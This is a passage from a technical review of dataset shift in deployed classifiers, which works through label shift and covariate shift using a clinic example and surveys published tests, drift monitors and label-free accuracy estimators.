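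Labels that people assign by eye have a different cause from labels that come from a laboratory. To determine whether the image causes the label, Castro and colleagues ask whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Editing the image could change a dermatologist's visual label of benign, suspicious or malignant, so the image causes that label. A biopsy result would stay the same, so in that case the disease causes the image.

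The same images can have both biopsy labels and visual labels from dermatologists. If melanoma becomes more common but looks the same as before, the biopsy labels follow label shift, while the visual labels follow covariate shift as long as the dermatologists keep the same standards. Radiology reports are harder to classify because the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the image.

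### Objections and replies

One objection is that knowing the direction of causation does not show which part changed. Castro and colleagues themselves list several kinds of change for each direction:

| Their name | Direction | What changes | Model that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population shift | Image causes label | The mix of people | Covariate shift |
| Annotation shift | Image causes label | How annotators label a given image | Neither |
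| Prevalence shift | Label causes image | The class proportions | Label shift |
| Manifestation shift | Label causes image | How the disease appears in the body | Neither |
| Acquisition shift | Either | How the scanner records the body | Neither in general |

The causal direction between image and label can suggest a default shift model and help identify changes that would make it wrong. If disease causes the image, the clinic should ask about new strains and new scanners. If annotators produce the label from the image, it should ask about new grading rules. The default is only as reliable as the answers, and a clinic may not know that a new strain has arrived.

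An unrecorded common cause of the inputs and the label can make both models fail when the cause or its effects change between populations. Suppose older people have more disease and their healthy tissue also looks different, and the target population is older. Label shift fails because the images within each class change. Covariate shift fails too, unless the image reveals everything about age that matters for the risk. But a study that recruits by diagnosis alone differs from the population by a label shift, whatever else affects both inputs and label. Lipton and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that neither model is true whenever an unobserved variable affects both, although they add that label shift may still be a good approximation.

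### What unlabelled data can refute

Under label shift, the target flag rate must lie between 10%, if nobody is ill, and 80%, if everyone is. A flag rate of 5% would imply a prevalence of (0.05 − 0.10) / 0.70 = −7%, so the operator can reject label shift if the sample is large enough to rule out chance. In general, label shift requires the distribution of target inputs to be a mixture of the source classes' input distributions, and most input distributions are not such mixtures.

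Covariate shift has no such requirement. For any target inputs that can all occur at the source, the operator can set

q(x, y) = q(x) · p(y | x)

and the result satisfies covariate shift and matches the observed inputs exactly. At a flag rate of 5% it gives a prevalence of 4.6% and an accuracy of 95.1%, both perfectly possible.

Whenever label shift fits the target inputs, covariate shift fits them too, so passing a check does not confirm label shift. A failed check rules out label shift because it shows that the target inputs are not a mixture of the source classes. This supports covariate shift only if the operator has already excluded concept shift and the joint models. Tasche's remark that the two models cannot be distinguished without target labels needs an exception for target inputs that are not such a mixture.

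### Checking the fit

With the flag as the only input, the check has little force, because label shift allows such a wide range of flag rates. More detailed inputs make it much stricter. Suppose the clinic separates clear from borderline flags, as in the earlier example where each made up half of the source flags and 70% of clear and 24% of borderline cases were ill. Then 59.5% of ill people and 2.8% of healthy people are clear cases. At a prevalence of 40%, label shift predicts these shares of the target:

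| | Predicted under label shift | Observed, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear flag | 25.5% | 19% |
| Borderline flag | 12.5% | 19% |
| No flag | 62% | 62% |

No other prevalence fits the observed shares either, because the clear flags would require a prevalence of about 29% and the borderline flags about 89%.

Comparing prevalence estimates from two classifiers reveals the same problem. A classifier that flags only clear cases gives an estimate of 29%, while the original gives 40%. Under label shift, the two estimates should differ only by chance. With 1,000 target cases and 1,000 labelled source cases, 100 of them ill, chance would rarely separate the estimates by more than 6 or 7 percentage points, so a gap of 11 is good evidence against label shift. This test works only if the classifiers use different information, because two nearly identical models will agree whether or not label shift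 holds.

The clinic can also compare strata, such as age groups. Under label shift, the odds of illness change by the same factor in every age group, so groups with equal prevalence at the source should still have equal prevalence in the target. In the earlier example, younger and older patients both had a source prevalence of 10%, but their estimated target prevalences were 20% and 28%. With 1,000 target cases, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

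The age mix is much stronger evidence against label shift. At the source, 20% of ill people and 20% of healthy people were older, so under label shift 20% of the target would be older too, whatever its proportion of ill people. The actual figure was 75%. Label shift cannot change the overall distribution of a feature that is unrelated to the label at the source, so such features are worth checking first.

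For inputs such as images, Lipton and colleagues suggest a more general comparison. The operator reweights the source cases by the estimated class weights and compares them with the target cases by average similarity, as in kernel mean matching. If label shift holds, the remaining difference should be about the size of sampling error. Comparing scores alone can miss changes that comparing richer features would find.

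### Published tests

*Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) turns the mixture requirement into a formal test for two classes. The test statistic is the distance between the target score distribution and the closest mixture of the two source score distributions. To get a p-value, the test simulates many datasets in which label shift holds at the estimated prevalence, then computes the share whose distance is at least as large as the real dataset's.

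The test checks label shift only for the score. This justifies a prevalence estimate based on that score, but not the assumption that label shift holds for the full inputs.

In four sets of simulations, the test rejected label shift about 5% of the time when it held, as intended. Vaz and colleagues report a high chance of detecting violations (high power), except near those where the target scores still look like a mixture of the source scores for positives and negatives. In one simulation, the source scores followed bell curves centred on 0 for negatives and 2 for positives, and 60% of target cases were positive. If the target negatives also move to 2, every target score comes from the curve for source positives. The scores then fit a prevalence of 100% perfectly, although the true figure is 60%, and a larger sample would not help the test detect the violation.

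Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, tried to identify the type of shift without labels. After detecting a change, their method estimates the target prevalence and resamples the source images to match it. If the image features no longer differ significantly from those of the target, the method reports a prevalence shift. If they still differ, it reports a mixed shift when resampling has removed a difference in the classifier's outputs, and a covariate shift otherwise.

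The tests used chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. The method correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts with 500 test images and 95% with 1,000. For shifts in the mix of scanners or data sources, it averaged 89% with 500 images, or 250 four-image exams for mammograms. It correctly identified 85% of mixed shifts with 1,000 images.

These rates depend on the kinds of covariate shift in the experiments. A different mix of scanners or of men and women changes the images in ways that a change of prevalence would not. A covariate shift towards images that look more like disease could leave no detectable difference after the prevalence adjustment, and the method would then misclassify it as prevalence shift. The same error would occur if the sample were too small to show the remaining difference. Roschewitz and colleagues define prevalence shift as leaving p(y | x) unchanged, which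 is the condition for covariate shift, but their adjustment relies on p(x | y) staying the same.

Several other tests have similar names but assume a shift model instead of checking whether it holds. Saerens and colleagues and Lipton and colleagues assume label shift and test whether the prevalence has changed. Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, combine a few labels with many unlabelled inputs to make such a test more powerful. They assume that p(x | y) has not changed for conclusions about the labels, and that p(x) has not changed for conclusions about p(y | x). A significant result from any of these tests is not evidence for the assumption behind it.

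With labels from both populations, an operator can test label shift directly. This avoids the false fits of the mixture test, because the operator can compare the inputs within each outcome instead of inferring how common the outcomes are. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) tests label shift this way for outcomes such as the time until death. Its null hypothesis is that people with the same outcome time have the same distribution of inputs in both populations. It estimates the distribution of outcome times with the Kaplan–Meier method, which accounts for people whose outcome has not yet occurred.

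### Evidence from real datasets

Most of these experiments show how well a test works on a known shift, not how often that shift occurs. Vaz and colleagues drew cases from five real datasets in new class proportions, so label shift held by construction. Roschewitz and colleagues used real patients and scanners but chose the proportions themselves. Castro and colleagues conjecture that truly random selection is rare in medical imaging, but they don't provide a count.

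Comparisons between populations that nobody resampled provide a little more evidence. Li and colleagues' driving images and Lee and colleagues' school data, described earlier, are both evidence against label shift. But neither shows that covariate shift held instead, and two cases are too few to establish how common either shift is.

A useful survey would need labels from many pairs of populations, such as patients at the same hospitals in successive years. It would compare p(x | y) and p(y | x) between the populations in each pair and state which features it used, since adding or removing a feature can change the type of shift. It would also need large samples, because tests on small ones would often lack the power to reject either model.

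### What a few labels can settle

In the running example, label shift and covariate shift disagree most about flagged people, of whom 84% are ill under label shift and 47% under covariate shift. Suppose the clinic confirms the diagnosis of ten randomly chosen flagged people and chooses covariate shift if six or fewer are ill. If label shift holds, six or fewer will be ill about 6% of the time. If covariate shift holds, seven or more will be ill about 13% of the time. Doubling the number of labels makes both mistakes rare:

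| Flagged people labelled | Choose covariate shift if | Wrong under label shift | Wrong under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 or fewer are ill | 6% | 13% |
| 20 | 13 or fewer are ill | 3% | 3% |

This rule works only for choosing between those two models. The milder strain described earlier also gives a flag rate of 38%, and 92% of the people flagged are ill. After labelling ten flagged people, the clinic would almost certainly choose label shift and report an accuracy of 86% instead of the true 62%. Labelling unflagged people would reveal the mistake, because 56% of them are ill, compared with the 13% expected under label shift. It is therefore worth labelling some unflagged people too, even though each of those labels is less useful for choosing between the two original models.

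A clinic that receives labels one at a time may want to stop as soon as the evidence is clear. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) gives a test that allows this. The clinic first fixes a label-shift correction without using the labels that will test it. For each new label, it divides the probability that the corrected posterior gave to that label by the probability that the source posterior gave to it, and it keeps a running product of these ratios. If the source posterior is still right, as under covariate shift, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, so the clinic can check after every label and stop once the product passes 20.

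In the running example, the ratios are:

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.79 | 0.30 |
| Not flagged | 5.35 | 0.89 |

If six flagged people in a row turned out to be ill, the product would reach 33, enough to favour the correction. If label shift holds, Choi's approximation gives the average number of labels the test needs as about 10 when all come from flagged people and about 16 when they come from a random sample of everyone.

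Choi tested the method on simulated problems with a numerical outcome instead of classes. When the mean outcome in the assumed correction had shifted by one standard deviation, the test supported the correct adjustment within 50 labels in 96.3% of runs. A test with its sample size fixed in advance did so in 99.3%. The false-alarm rate over 200 labels was 3.25%.

The false-alarm rate rose to about 36% when the outcomes had twice the variance the source model predicted, and to about 91% at four times the predicted variance. A badly calibrated model can therefore set off the test when there is no label shift. Even with a calibrated model, passing the test shows only that the correction predicts better than the source posterior. It does not show that the correction is the right size or that label shift holds exactly.

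Vaz and colleagues use a few target labels to improve the estimate of prevalence. They average the label-shift estimate with the share of positives among the labelled target cases, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error. In tests with 10 to 50 target labels, the combined estimate had about 0.71 times the error of either one alone when the two were similarly accurate. But the method calculates the weights on the assumption that label shift holds.

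Suppose instead that covariate shift holds, and the clinic has 1,000 unlabelled target cases, exact source rates and 50 random labels. The true prevalence is 19.4%. The label-shift estimate is 40% and appears very precise, so it gets about 87% of the weight, and the combined estimate is typically about 37%. The labels alone would give about 19%, plus or minus 11 points, so the clinic would usually notice the conflict with 40% if it compared the two estimates before averaging them.

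## Alarms for a change in the data

Operators often examine the data only when a monitor raises an alarm. The monitor computes a statistic from each batch of new cases and raises an alarm if the value would be unlikely under its null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that the inputs have not changed, an alarm is evidence that they have. Concluding that accuracy has also fallen requires a further assumption, which differs from monitor to monitor.

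### Tests on inputs

A two-sample test asks whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. When it compares source inputs with target inputs, its null hypothesis is q(x) = p(x), and it needs no labels. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared four such tests:

| Test | Statistic | Data it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Largest gap between the two cumulative distributions | One number per case |
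| Chi-squared | Squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count, then added up | Categories |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Average similarity within the source sample plus that within the target sample, minus twice the average similarity between them | Many features at once |
| Domain classifier | Accuracy of a second classifier at telling source from target, on held-out cases | Any input |

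The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test handles one feature at a time. With K features, the operator can apply the Bonferroni correction and raise an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α / K, where α is the chosen false-alarm rate.

In the running example, the flag rate rises from 17% to 38%. With 1,000 cases from each population, the chi-squared statistic is 111, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. But large samples can make even trivial changes significant. With 100,000 cases from each population, a rise from 17% to 17.4% gives a p-value of about 0.02, although accuracy would fall by only 0.06 points under label shift and 0.2 points under covariate shift.

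An alarm also doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell. Under covariate shift, accuracy falls only if the classifier gets the new inputs wrong more often than the old ones. A fall in the flag rate to 5% would also set off the test, but accuracy would rise to 95.1%.

### Tests on predictions

Tests on raw images or long records need a lot of data, so Lipton and colleagues test the classifier's predictions instead. They prove that the predictions have the same distribution in the source and target data if and only if the class proportions are the same. The proof assumes that label shift holds, every target class occurs in the source data, and the confusion matrix C is invertible.

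The proof uses the equation behind the confusion-matrix estimator, C · w = μ, where w lists the class weights and μ the target's prediction shares. At the source every weight is 1, so C · 1 gives the source's prediction shares. If the target's shares equal the source's, then C · w = C · 1, and because C is invertible, every weight is 1. Conversely, if every weight is 1, the shares are equal. In the running example, the flag rate is 0.10 + 0.70π, which equals 17% only if the prevalence π is 10%.

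Under label shift, an alarm means that the prevalence has changed, unless it is a false alarm due to chance. Accuracy may have risen or fallen, because the test reacts to changes in either direction. In the running example, accuracy is 0.90 − 0.10π, so it falls if the disease becomes more common and rises if it becomes rarer.

Lipton and colleagues tried the test on MNIST by removing some of the fives from the source data. When they removed none, the false-alarm rate was correct. When they removed half, the test, which compares predictions, detected the shift more often than a kernel test on the images and nearly as often as a test that compared the true labels.

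Without the label shift assumption, an alarm is still evidence that the inputs have changed, because the distribution of predictions can't change unless the distribution of inputs does. But it is no longer evidence that the prevalence has changed. The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the inputs are unchanged, because they can change without affecting how often the classifier makes each prediction. Suppose covariate shift holds and borderline flagged cases replace all the clear ones, so that 24% of flagged people are ill instead of 47%. The flag rate stays at 17%, but accuracy falls from 89% to 85.1%. A test on scores that separate clear from borderline cases would detect this change, but no test on scores or inputs can detect a pure concept shift.

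### The 2018 experiments on images

Rabanser and colleagues simulated ten kinds of shift on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including noise, rotated images, adversarial changes and missing digits. They varied the strength of the shift and the share of images affected, and repeated each test on five random splits of the data. With the significance level at 5%, the tests detected these shares of the shifts:

| Test | 100 target images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
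|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on predicted probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Chi-squared on predicted classes | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy on features from an untrained network | 43% | 61% | not run |

The test on predicted probabilities worked best on average, even though most of the simulated shifts were not label shifts. That average depends on the mix of shifts, however. With 10,000 images, the test always detected strong noise but detected weak noise only 10% of the time. It detected the one pure change in class proportions 40% of the time with 1,000 images and 70% with 10,000. The mildest version of that change removed a tenth of one digit's images, which lowers the digit's share only from about 10% to 9.1%.

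Some of the changes the tests detected were harmless. In COIL-100, a collection of objects photographed from all sides, the source contained views from 0° to 175° and the target contained views from 180° to 355°. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. They also detected a difference between MNIST's own training and test sets, where the sixes have slightly different shapes.

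Rabanser and colleagues suggest separating harmful from harmless shifts by labelling the cases that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target, then checking the deployed classifier on those. This needs few labels but can exaggerate the harm. In the running example, the domain classifier would pick flagged people. Under covariate shift, the deployed classifier classifies 47% of them correctly, the same as at the source, while its accuracy on the whole target is 78.4%.

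### Disagreement between models

Another group of monitors searches for models that do well on the source but make different predictions from the deployed model on the target. Models that are accurate on the source mostly agree where labelled source cases are plentiful, but they can differ widely where such cases are scarce, and the deployed model may be wrong there.

D3M, the monitor that Nguyen and colleagues propose, works in three steps:

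1. Train a network whose last layer is a probability distribution over weights, so that sampling from it gives many slightly different models. Their average prediction serves as the deployed model.
2. Draw many batches of held-out source inputs. For each batch, record the highest rate at which any sampled model disagrees with the deployed one.
3. Compute the same maximum for each target batch, and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded values.

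The monitor needs no target labels, and no source data once it is running. If the target inputs follow the source distribution, it raises false alarms at about the chosen rate. Its other guarantees apply to an idealised two-class version and assume covariate shift, with a fixed rule that determines each input's label.

If the true rule belongs to the family of models considered, a fall in accuracy implies that some model accurate on the source disagrees with the deployed one more on the target than on the source, because the true rule is one such model. For the converse, that a rise in disagreement implies a fall in accuracy, Nguyen and colleagues require the disagreement rate to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε bounds the models' error on the source and κ bounds how much the probability of any set of inputs can differ between source and target. But the inputs on which two models disagree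 are one such set, so the disagreement rate can rise by at most κ. As stated, the condition can never hold when there is a shift, so it does not establish that an alarm means accuracy has fallen.

In the running example, the rule that labels everyone healthy is 90% accurate at the source, slightly more than the classifier's 89%. The two disagree only about the people the classifier flags, so their disagreement rises from 17% to 38%. A monitor that compared the classifier with this rule would raise an alarm even in the earlier example where accuracy rises to 90.9%.

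Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with other monitors on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. One of these was Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that retrains models during deployment. With 50 target cases and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the detection rates were:

| Monitor | Heart disease, new hospital | CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs | Tissue slides, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
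| Test on predictions | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Domain classifier | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The disagreement methods were far better on the photographs, where the change was subtle. But D3M's detection rate on the heart disease data varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points over ten runs.

Because every shift in that comparison was harmful, it did not test whether the monitors stay silent when they should. *When to Trust a PFN* did, running CALD, the disagreement monitor described under concept shift, on seven harmful and seven benign shifts. The deployed models were TabPFN and a similar model called TabICL. With false alarms set to 5% when nothing has changed, averaging the reported rates over the datasets gives:

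| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Highest predicted probability | 95% | 45% |
| Two-sample test on predicted probabilities | 88% | 47% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 94% | 17% |

CALD with TabICL has the best combination, but its lead over tracking the model's confidence is modest. CALD with TabPFN does no better than a two-sample test on predictions. The researchers chose CALD's learning rate for each dataset using data known to be shifted, which an operator would not have. However, they report similar average detection with a fixed rate.

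They also prove that this kind of monitor can't perfectly separate harmful shifts from benign ones. Accuracy changes only if cases move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes, but the monitor also reacts to movement elsewhere. Their proof that CALD detects shifts applies only when source and target barely overlap, and its condition failed on all ten benchmarks where they checked it.

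### A test that has to approve the model

The monitors described so far raise no alarm when they have too little data. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the null hypothesis that accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin. It declares the model suitable only if the test rejects this hypothesis; otherwise the result is inconclusive.

The filter needs no target labels. It fits a logistic regression on labelled source cases to predict whether each of the model's predictions is correct, using signals such as the model's confidence. It then compares the average predicted correctness of the target cases with that of a source test set.

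Suppose the clinic uses the flag as the only signal and allows accuracy to fall by 5 points. Predicted correctness is 47% for flagged people and 97.6% for the others. Even if the flag rate stays at 17%, the filter would approve the classifier only about a quarter of the time with 30 cases from each population, and about 80% of the time with 180 cases from each.

Approval is reliable only if the predicted correctness is also calibrated on the target. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible to ensure without assumptions about the shift. Assuming covariate shift is enough if the signals keep all the information about whether a prediction is correct. Under the earlier pure concept shift, accuracy falls by more than 6 points, to 82.7%, while the flag rate stays at 17%, and the filter would still approve the classifier. Under label shift at a flag rate of 38%, it would usually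 withhold approval, although accuracy falls by only 3 points. The researchers suggest adjusting the margin to allow for poor calibration, but measuring the calibration error requires target labels.

About 29,000 experiments tested the filter on satellite images, online comments and microscope images of cells. On the satellite images, it correctly identified every fall in accuracy of more than 3 points. The method was designed for covariate shift, so this result is little evidence of how well it handles changes in the posterior.

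### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If a clinic tests a fresh batch every week and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Testing a growing dataset after each new case has the same problem, and a false alarm becomes almost certain if the testing continues long enough. The clinic could divide the 5% among the 52 tests, but it would then need more data to detect a real change and would have to fix the number of tests in advance.

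Betting-based tests avoid this. The clinic could start with a stake of 1 and bet against the null hypothesis that the flag rate is 17%. It would multiply the stake by 0.38 / 0.17 = 2.24 for each flagged person and by 0.62 / 0.83 = 0.75 for each unflagged person. If the null hypothesis is true, the average factor is 0.17 × 2.24 + 0.83 × 0.75 = 1, so the bet is fair. Each factor is an e-value, a nonnegative statistic whose average under the null hypothesis is at most 1. Statisticians multiply e-values from successive steps to accumulate evidence.

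By Ville's inequality, the stake in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, which is also why Choi's running product could use that threshold. If a gambler stops on reaching 20, their average final stake is at least 20 times the probability of reaching it. No stopping plan makes a fair game profitable, so that average can't exceed the starting stake of 1, and the probability is at most 1/20. The clinic can therefore check after every case. If the flag rate rises to 38%, the stake reaches 20 after about 25 cases on average.

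That alarm indicates only that the flag rate has changed. To test for harm, the clinic can label randomly chosen cases and bet on the errors. Suppose it tolerates an error rate of up to 16%, 5 points above the source rate of 11%. If covariate shift has raised the error rate to 21.6%, the best fixed bets reach the alarm threshold of 20 after about 280 labels on average. Under label shift the error rate is 14%, which is within the tolerance, so the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below 5%.

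### Sequential tests of the loss

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that operators should care whether a shift is harmful, not whether it is a covariate shift or a label shift. Either type can be benign. For example, if two classes are well separated, changing their proportions from 70:30 to 30:70 hardly affects a good classifier.

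The null hypothesis is that the model's average loss since deployment has never exceeded its source loss by more than a tolerance. The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the deployment loss exceeds an upper bound on the source loss by more than that tolerance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses the same rule, but this monitor computes its lower bound from labels alone.

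The test needs labels for at least some target cases, though they may arrive late. It assumes that the loss is bounded and the cases are independent, but it doesn't require a model of the shift, and it remains valid if the distribution keeps drifting. If only some cases are labelled, they must be representative of the rest. Under these conditions, an alarm indicates that the shift is harmful, subject to the chosen false-alarm rate.

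A monitor that averages errors since deployment can be slow to detect a change. Suppose the error rate is 11% for the first 10,000 cases and then jumps to 21.6%. If the tolerance is 5 points, the running average takes about 8,900 more cases to cross the 16% threshold, even if the clinic labels every case. To detect changes faster, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any test does. This guarantees a minimum average time until a false alarm, but no longer limits the chance of ever having one.

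The monitor in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) needs no target labels. It uses a second model to predict the deployed model's errors and raises an alarm when significantly more cases have a high predicted error than at the source. Its alarms indicate harm only if the predicted errors still track the real ones. In the clinic, flagged people have the highest predicted error, so the monitor would raise an alarm after any large rise in flags, even if most of the newly flagged people are ill.

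### Betting on predictions

Tenzer and colleagues combine betting with a few labels and many unlabelled inputs. At each step, they fit a model to a fresh labelled batch, use it to predict labels for the unlabelled inputs, and summarise the predictions in a positive score K₀. They then simulate M datasets from the null distribution and process each in the same way to get scores K₁ to K_M. The e-value is

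e = (M + 1) · K₀ / (K₀ + K₁ + … + K_M)

If the null hypothesis is true, the real dataset is another draw from the same distribution as the simulated ones, so e averages 1 no matter how bad the predictions are. If the real dataset scores three times as high as each of 19 simulated datasets, then e = 20 × 3 / 22 = 2.7. After three such batches, the product of the e-values exceeds 20.

An alarm by itself shows only that the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from the null. It can be attributed to the class proportions only by assuming label shift, and to the posterior only by assuming that the input distribution is unchanged. In the latter case, the unlabelled inputs alone provide no evidence of a change, and the signal comes from the labels used to fit the model.

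A monitor can apply the label shift version of the test to accuracy by treating "the classifier is wrong" as the label and an automatic judgement of each answer as the input. A significant rise in the rate of "wrong" judgements then means that accuracy has fallen, provided the judge is as reliable as before on both right and wrong answers. If the judge becomes stricter, the test can raise an alarm even though accuracy has not changed.

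The operator must also know the null distribution well enough to simulate it. Tenzer and colleagues prove that using an approximation raises the false-alarm rate by at most the distance between the true and approximate distributions of all the data so far. This bound grows as batches accumulate, so small errors may matter in a monitor that runs for years.

The monitors compare as follows:

| Monitor | Null hypothesis | Target labels | When an alarm means lower accuracy |
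|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test on inputs | Same input distribution | None | Covariate shift towards inputs the classifier gets wrong more often |
| Two-sample test on predictions | Same distribution of predictions | None | Label shift towards classes it gets wrong more often |
| Disagreement monitor | Batch comes from the source distribution | None | Covariate shift, if the deployed model is the one that is wrong |
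| Suitability filter | Accuracy has fallen by more than the margin | None | No alarm; approval is reliable if predicted correctness is calibrated on the target |
| Sequential test of the loss | Average loss within the tolerance | Some | Under any shift |
| Sequential test of predicted errors | Average loss within the tolerance | None | If predicted errors still track real ones |
| Betting on predictions | Error rate unchanged | A few per batch | Label shift, with "right" and "wrong" as the classes |

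### Hospital records and monitors in use

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on past hospital records, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on admissions before 2018 and tested it on each later half-year. Accuracy hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the monitors they compared it with. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data. Accuracy clearly fell, and all the monitors detected the larger shifts. The second shift was artificial, and neither test shows how hospital staff would respond to alarms.

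Evidence from deployed models is less encouraging. Solozobov cites a 2022 study by Eck and colleagues of models used in supply chains. All their Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests were highly significant, but none of the differences mattered operationally, so the alarms did not help operators judge when to act.

Many companies use the population stability index instead, which adds up (q − p) · log(q / p) over categories or ranges of a score. Solozobov gives 0.2 as the usual alarm threshold. The index measures the size of a change, not its statistical significance, so a rise in the flag rate from 17% to 17.4% doesn't set off an alarm, however large the sample. A rise from 17% to 38% gives an index of 0.23, just above the threshold.

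Payment companies add other signals. According to Solozobov, Stripe uses customer disputes and early indications from card authentication as partial labels for its fraud models, while Adyen runs extra models in the background and watches for disagreement. These systems are proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check how many failures they catch or miss. Stripe's disputes provide evidence about the labels, but Adyen's background models cannot if they receive only the inputs.

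## Estimating accuracy without labels

After an alarm, the operator usually wants to know how accurate the classifier is now. Importance weighting and the confusion-matrix method estimate this accuracy under a stated shift model. Many other methods estimate it from the classifier's confidence or from disagreement between models, often without stating a shift model. They still depend on one, because no method can be right under every shift.

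### Average confidence

A classifier's confidence in a case is the probability it gives to the label it predicts, and average confidence is the mean over the target cases. This is the averaging estimator for covariate shift, with the classifier's own scores used as the posterior. If the scores in the running example equal the source posteriors, the classifier's confidence is 47.1% for flagged people and 97.6% for the others, so at a flag rate of 38% its average confidence is 78.4%. Average confidence would still be 78.4% if label shift held and the true accuracy were 86%.

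Many implementations use the highest probability given to any class. This equals the confidence in the prediction only if the classifier always predicts the most probable class, but the clinic's classifier flags people whose risk is below 50%. The highest probabilities average 80.6%, which is the accuracy of a rule that never flags anyone.

Average confidence correctly estimates accuracy whenever the confidence is calibrated on the target data, and the assumed type of shift determines how to calibrate it. If the clinic first corrects its scores for a prevalence of 40%, as the maximum-likelihood method does under label shift, the confidence becomes 84.2% for flagged people and 87.1% for the rest, with an average of 86%.

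Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, derive confidence intervals for the estimate. In the running example, the 95% interval for accuracy on 1,000 target cases is 76.3% to 80.4%, assuming the scores are right and the cases are independent. Under label shift, the true accuracy would be far outside this interval. In simulated covariate shifts, average confidence often beat more complex estimators, but the ranking depended heavily on the case.

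### Difference of confidences

Neural networks are often overconfident, which makes average confidence too high. Difference of confidences, a method from Guillory and colleagues (2021), starts from the measured source accuracy and adds only the change in average confidence:

estimated accuracy = source accuracy + (mean target confidence − mean source confidence)

Difference of confidences takes the accuracy at the source and subtracts the drop in average confidence from source to target, so overconfidence cancels if its average is the same in both populations. The miscalibrated model from the section on covariate shift puts the risk at 57% for flagged people and 0.4% for the others. Its average confidence is 92.4% at the source, where accuracy is 89%, and 83.4% in the target. The estimate is therefore 89 − (92.4 − 83.4), or 80.1% using unrounded figures, which is much closer to the covariate-shift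 answer of 78.4% than the average confidence of 83.4% is. It is still too high because the model is more overconfident about flagged people, who are more common in the target.

Garg and colleagues, whose 2022 paper contains the impossibility result, print this formula as an estimate of the error rate, but the estimated error would then fall when confidence falls. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) gives the correct formula for errors, which uses one minus the confidence instead.

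Another version fits a line that predicts the change in accuracy from the change in confidence. This requires several labelled targets, or artificial ones made by resampling the source data, and the line must also hold for the new target.

### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which counts doubtful cases instead of averaging the confidence:

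1. Choose a score that is higher when the classifier is more certain. They use either the highest class probability or the negative entropy, Σ p log p, which is highest when one class has all the probability.
2. On labelled source cases not used in training, find the threshold t for which the share of cases scoring below t equals the classifier's error rate.
3. Estimate the target error rate as the share of target cases that score below t.

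In the running example, the source error rate is 11%, and the classifier is least confident about the 17% of people with a flag. With only two distinct scores, the clinic has to break ties at random, so it counts 11 of every 17 flagged people as errors. In the target, 38% of people have a flag, so the estimated error rate is 0.38 × 11/17 = 24.6% and the estimated accuracy is 75.4%. This is too low under both kinds of shift, since the true accuracy is 78.4% under covariate shift and 86% under label shift.

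The method's estimate is accurate when the number of correct predictions below the threshold equals the number of errors above it, because the two kinds of mistake then cancel. Step 2 ensures this balance at the source, and the method assumes that it carries over to the target. In the running example, both shares are 5.2% at the source. Under covariate shift, 11.6% of target cases are correct predictions below the threshold and 8.6% are errors above it, which accounts for the 3-point gap.

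### The 2022 experiments

Garg and colleagues tested the estimators on images and text after recalibrating the networks' scores on source data by temperature scaling. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, with negative entropy as the score for the threshold method:

| Target | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement of two models | Thresholded confidence |
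|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet photographs, synthetic corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews by new reviewers | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar subpopulations | 16.1 | 15.6 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Nonliving-26, new subpopulations | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence had the lowest error in every row. Switching the score to the highest probability raised its error from 0.8 to 2.2 points on the natural ImageNet shifts but lowered it from 4.9 to 2.5 on the corrupted images. An operator without target labels would not know which score to use.

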